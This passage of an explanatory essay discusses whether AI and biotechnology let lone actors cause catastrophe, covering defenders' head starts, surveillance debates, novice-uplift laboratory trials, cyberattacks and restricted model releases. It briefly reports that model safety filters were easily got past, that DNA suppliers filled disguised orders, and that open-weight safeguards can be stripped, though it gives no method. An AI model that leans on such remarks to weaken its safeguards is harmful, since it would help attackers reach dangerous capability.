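Bostrom adds that whether a recipe works depends on the state of the world as well as on the laws of nature. A pathogen that would cause a pandemic in one population may fail in another whose immune systems can deal with it. Defenders can therefore remove some vulnerabilities without suppressing the knowledge behind them.

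### Whether defenders get new technology first

Early versions of a technology are usually expensive and hard to use, so large organizations tend to have them before lone individuals do. Most of these organizations are governments, companies and universities that do not want to destroy civilization, and they have far more money and staff than any terrorist. If they use their head start to develop vaccines, detectors and air filters, a dangerous individual who later gains the same capability will already face defences. This is an objection only to the last of the three claims, that defences will fail to keep up.

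In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) asks whether it is wise to speed up science if science will soon allow more people to engineer deadly viruses. He calls the period of higher risk the "time of perils". Faster science would start it sooner, but might also end it sooner by producing defences. Clancy describes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth can raise the yearly risk and still reduce the total. In an invented example, a 1% yearly risk lasting a century gives a 63% chance of disaster, while a 2% yearly risk lasting 30 years gives a 45% chance.

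Clancy takes his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. Half were specialists, and half were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-range questions. Both groups estimated the chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The median was about 10% among the specialists and 4% among the superforecasters. Clancy calculates that the specialists' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction was 140 times higher than the superforecasters'.

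Faster science is worth the risk under the superforecasters' estimates, unless one places an extremely high value on the distant future. Under the specialists' estimates, it may do more harm than good if the future is worth more than about a century of present welfare. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but both sets of estimates are judgements about unprecedented events, and they cover engineered pathogens from any source, including states.

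A head start helps only if it lasts longer than it takes to build the defence. Sotos points out that without a vaccine given in advance, people have to detect an attack, identify the agent, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the infection takes hold. They may have to repeat this for every new pathogen, while the attacker needs only one that works. Air filters and outbreak monitoring, which Bostrom recommends, avoid part of this problem because they can help against diseases that nobody predicted.

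The argument also depends on the technology. States have had nuclear weapons since 1945, yet none has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. A head start for well-meaning organizations also doesn't protect anyone from those organizations' own accidents, or from an employee who turns against them.

### The dispute over surveillance

If no defence is ready in time, the remaining option is to stop attackers before they act. Bostrom calls giving up dangerous technology "exceedingly unpromising" as a general policy, and he thinks improving people's motives would not be enough because some dangerous people would remain. He concludes that a general ability to stabilize a vulnerable world requires much stronger global governance and extremely effective preventive policing. Policing matters most for Type-1 vulnerabilities, since a state would have to intercept anyone who began preparing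 an act of mass destruction.

To show what this might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI flags suspicious behaviour, and "freedom officers" look into it. The Orwellian name is deliberate. Bostrom does not recommend building such a system now, and leaves open whether it would be desirable overall. He argues that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

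That argument is persuasive once the danger is known. But Bostrom adds that in some scenarios the system would have to be in place before anyone invents the technology. People would have to give up their privacy before they could know whether the threat was real.

Hanson objected that Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger government because Bostrom considers them well known. Hanson argued that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits should look equally hard for unfamiliar dangers. Tyranny is a familiar danger, but technology could make it worse. A government able to stop every terrorist could also stop every opponent, and a worldwide government of that kind might never fall. Bostrom concedes in his notes that such a project could be subverted or inspire copies without democratic safeguards.

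In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply in *Global Policy*, Milan Ćirković argues that surveillance could also create the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. If so, gradually expanding surveillance could lead to repression, which would make more people want to destroy civilization and so increase the demand for surveillance.

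Ćirković's evidence is mainly the novel, but the heroine's chief ally there is an American billionaire radicalized by ecological ideas, not by repression. Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneesh cult did not arise in totalitarian states either. Still, the feedback can matter even if repression is only one cause of radicalization. If surveillance stops half of all attacks, the remaining attacks need only double to cancel the gain, but if it stops 99%, they would have to increase a hundredfold. Ćirković's warning therefore applies most strongly to the partial, gradual measures that governments are most likely to adopt. He accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky enough world.

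Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. The mathematician John von Neumann gave a reason to doubt this approach in a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate them for long. An attacker could also use a good map to find the black balls.

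Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic risks and still leave people at least as much liberty as they have today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", by which he means very strong guarantees, not mathematical proof. He is encouraged because there are obvious improvements to try, since past systems had little outside oversight and rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives. But he has no design, and any guarantee would have to survive a government that wanted to remove it.

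Even an honestly run surveillance system would produce many false alarms. Suppose it watches 8 billion people and catches all 8,000 who are planning an attack, but also wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 each year. It would flag about 800,000 innocent people, roughly 99% of everyone it flagged. If it watched only a million people with access to relevant laboratories, the same error rate would produce about 100 false alarms.

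This favours the narrower measures that Bostrom suggests starting with, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, stricter checks on customers who buy biological supplies, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. He warns that these measures cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time. They would stop working if people could make the same materials at home with unmonitored equipment.

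## What AI has changed, up to December 2026

Rees's 2003 book already covered AI. Reviews in Issues in Science and Technology and The Independent list superintelligent computers or robots among its hazards, alongside engineered pathogens and self-reproducing nanomachines. But this hazard has little to do with individuals gaining destructive power, because people fear what such a machine might do itself, whoever owns it.

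By the time Rees published *On the Future* in 2018, he also saw AI as a tool that people could misuse. In Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future*, an interview about the book, he named it alongside biotechnology and computing as a technology that could let a small group, or even one person, trigger a catastrophe. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Martin Rees on the Prospects for Humanity* (2018), an October podcast, he said that "we should worry far more about bio threats than about AI". A few months later, in a House of Lords address also called *On the Future* (2019), he warned that the global village "will have its village idiots and they'll have global range".

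The rapid progress of AI since then has hardly changed how Rees ranks the threats. On the podcast Keen On America, some time after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, Rees was "very skeptical" that AI would take over. He was more afraid of engineered pathogens and a collapse of electricity and data networks. He repeated this in the Lords debate *AI Regulation Bill* (2026) on 4 June, and said Hinton's talk of human extinction may be an exaggeration. Three weeks later, in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), he repeated his 2003 point that others can detect someone building a nuclear weapon, "but a lone person in a lab can create a pathogen".

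Rees's thesis covers only some of the dangers people associate with AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. A misaligned system could be dangerous even if one well-meaning company had the only copy, so this danger depends little on how many people have access. Accidents can have features of both. Someone who gives an AI system a careless instruction and then cannot stop it has made the kind of error Rees worried about, even though the system does the damage.

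### Expertise, labour and speed

Pinker argued that very few people both want to cause mass death and have the skill and discipline to do it. AI could weaken that argument without changing what anyone wants. People can ask a chatbot technical questions that would make a human expert suspicious. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can do work that used to require accomplices, who might lose heart or call the police. Agents also work much faster than people.

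Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, give a rough idea of the savings from AI in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025). They imagine half a dozen mathematicians looking for a better way to factor large numbers, which would help to break codes, and estimate that pursuing one promising long shot would cost perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all would fail, but that does not matter if checking them is cheap.

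This suggests that AI will help small groups with computer attacks before it helps them with biological ones. A program can test an attack on a copy of the target in seconds and try again. A biology experiment can take days or weeks, uses up materials, and may fail without showing why. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, argues that with AI guidance a group like Aum Shinrikyo could do far more damage than the cult did. AI could plausibly supply information that such a group lacks, but it is less likely to make up for a lack of practice.

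Grey and Segerie restate Rees's thesis as an increase in how many people can be harmed with the technology of the day. They suggest that someone with a rock in the Stone Age could perhaps harm five people, someone with a bomb a few hundred years ago could harm 100, and one person with a nuclear weapon in 1945 could harm 250,000. They estimate that a nuclear winter today could harm almost 5 billion people, and suppose that one person misusing a sufficiently powerful AI could harm everybody.

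The numbers are only illustrative, and the nuclear ones do not fit the argument. Nobody could have built or dropped the bomb alone in 1945, and it would take a war between states to cause a nuclear winter. Rees used the bomb as his contrast for this reason. Without those two figures, the series jumps from 100 people to all of humanity, and the final figure is an assumption about AI far more powerful than any that exists. The series shows how destructive humanity's tools have become, which few people dispute, but it gives little evidence of how much of that power one person can use.

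### Novices in a real laboratory

Better evidence comes from studies of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Uplift looks large on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

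In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could make use of such models. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and they worked on problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had answered questions from four of the sets without AI, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

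The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. The novices were therefore not getting all they could from the models, and some of the measured uplift may have come from copying out good answers, which would not help much at a laboratory bench.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. In the summer of 2025 they worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. A randomly chosen half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched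 off, while the others had only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the gap means nothing. But there was no sign of a large benefit from AI, which is striking because Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial that about 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it.

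The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs that AI helped: participants with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, and 69% of them kept cells growing, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

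Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits what Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found about tacit knowledge, since a video can show a beginner what to do with their hands.

An attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not, because the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials. But the participants used models from mid-2025, which were several generations old by December 2026, and had only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is good evidence that high test scores exaggerated what novices could do in 2025, but much weaker evidence about what they can do now.

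Even a large uplift might not raise the risk in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One possible reason is that an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

### What developers and other scientists concluded

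Leading developers have worried more about their own models than the laboratory trial alone would justify. Zhang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 notably improved novices' performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, though the tests had only about 8 to 10 participants. The results contributed to Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, although the company said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

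Studies of novices may also miss the risk from people who already have relevant skills. Grey and Segerie cite an estimate that about 30,000 people in 2022 had the skills to follow even basic instructions for assembling a virus. AI could make these people more dangerous even if it doesn't give anyone else those skills. According to the notes for a podcast interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in January 2026, Anthropic's research found that AI makes biologists with PhDs meaningfully better at weapons-relevant tasks, and that the effect grows with each generation of models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents let experts test far more designs than before, and can do some design work that previously required specialist training.

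Many scientists still regard physical work as the main barrier. The US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that no available AI tool could design a new virus, and that anyone with a design would still have to produce the agent physically. The claim about design was outdated by September 2025, when researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. The claim about production has held up better, and the low completion rates in Hong and colleagues' trial support it.

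Safeguards are a less dependable barrier. Nearly 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be misused from the models, despite the filters. Companies that make DNA to order are supposed to catch dangerous requests, but Grey and Segerie describe a 2023 test by MIT researchers in which 12 of the 13 members of the main industry group filled disguised orders. Generous and colleagues call the guardrails on AI models "notoriously brittle". Even so, they concluded in November 2025 that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society, though they added that this might reflect only the current state of the technology.

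### Attackers and defenders in computing

A single mistake can already do enormous damage to computer networks. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped flights, led hospitals to cancel operations and, according to Grey and Segerie, cost more than $5 billion. Rees had worried about this kind of breakdown, and it happened without an attacker or AI.

AI makes deliberate attacks cheaper. Grey and Segerie cite a 2024 study in which AI agents could break into some websites for about $10 an attempt, roughly an eighth of what a human expert would cost. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists the spread of AI-enabled cyberweapons among the most concerning dangers.

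AI can also make attacks faster. Grey and Segerie warn of attacks that take minutes instead of weeks and succeed before human defenders can respond. AI systems search code for flaws much faster than people do. But finding a flaw is easier than profiting from it, and attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. Many people who look for flaws want to fix them.

Even if attackers exploit only a small share of the software flaws that people find, the number of attacks can still grow. If AI doubles the number of flaws found and that share stays the same, attackers will exploit twice as many. Counting flaws also doesn't measure damage, since one flaw in widely used software can do more harm than a thousand in obscure software.

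Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on how quickly people can repair the flaws it finds. Grey and Segerie think AI may favour attackers, because they need only one weakness and many organizations struggle with even basic security. A large software company can also use AI to make the repairs, but a volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings may only get a longer list of problems, and a hospital with old equipment may not install a fix for months. Attackers have more flaws to exploit until defenders catch up, but defenders have an advantage in the long run because they can check their software before releasing it and permanently remove flaws.

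### How much time a restriction buys

Companies can give defenders a head start by holding back their most capable models. The main limit on this is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer releases such a model, it cannot take it back or stop users from removing the safeguards. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that open-weight models were not far behind those of the leading companies. If the gap is six months, anyone could download the hacking ability of a restricted model six months after its developer finished it.

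Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 shows how a developer can restrict access to a model. One speaker in the June Lords debate, which Westminster Brief reproduces, said the company released the model only to a select group of partners. The UK's AI Security Institute also received it for safety testing, the only government organization outside the United States to do so. Another speaker said Anthropic had kept the model from the public because of its dangerous capabilities, and warned that a company more driven by profit might not hold back at all.

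Choosing users in this way resembles the background checks that Bostrom suggested for laboratory staff. It keeps the capability away from most people while leaving it to those who can use it for defence. But it does not help if someone steals the model, or if someone inside an approved organization turns malicious, as the FBI believed happened with the anthrax letters of 2001. Six months is long enough to fix many software flaws, if the maintainers have the staff, but not to rebuild a hospital's computer system or prepare for an unknown pathogen.

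### Concentrated power and slow adoption

A different worry is that AI will make a few companies and governments too powerful, because they own the computing power. Rees raised this possibility in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he imagined a "hyper computer" that could give its controller dominance of international finance and strategy. In his 2019 address he said that data was already shifting power from governments to global companies. Some new weapons would also favour large organizations. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a single large aircraft hangar could hold one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth, but making that many would require industrial capacity.

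Rees's thesis can hold even if AI mainly concentrates power, because it concerns how much harm one person can do, which can rise even as that person's share of total power falls. For example, a company can have the best AI in the world while everyone else downloads models that are not far behind.

Concentration also gives governments a point of control that biology lacks. Training a leading model takes data centres that are about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant. Once a developer publishes the model, though, people can download it and rent the hardware to run it, so controlling it becomes more like controlling a computer virus.

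The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will change the world as quickly as its test scores suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that powerful inventions take decades to spread through an economy because organizations have to change how they work, and that the spread is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The laboratory trial is an example of the gap between the knowledge a model can supply and what its users can do with it.

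This objection is weaker against Rees than against forecasts of rapid economic change. A criminal does not need approval from a regulator or a purchasing department to use AI, and one early adopter may be enough to do serious harm. Slow adoption could even make things worse, since hospitals, water companies and local governments tend to change slowly and have the most to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want more investment in defences outside the models. They point out that a request to a model for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so filters have to catch the fraudulent emails when they arrive.

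Biological attacks are harder to defend against in this way. Grey and Segerie put the cost of developing a new virus at around $100,000 and the cost of a vaccine against it at over $1 billion. If AI made both ten times cheaper, the vaccine would still cost 10,000 times as much as the virus. A government can afford the difference, because one vaccine can protect a whole population. Time is a harder problem, because AI may shorten the search for a vaccine to days without removing the later delays Sotos described.
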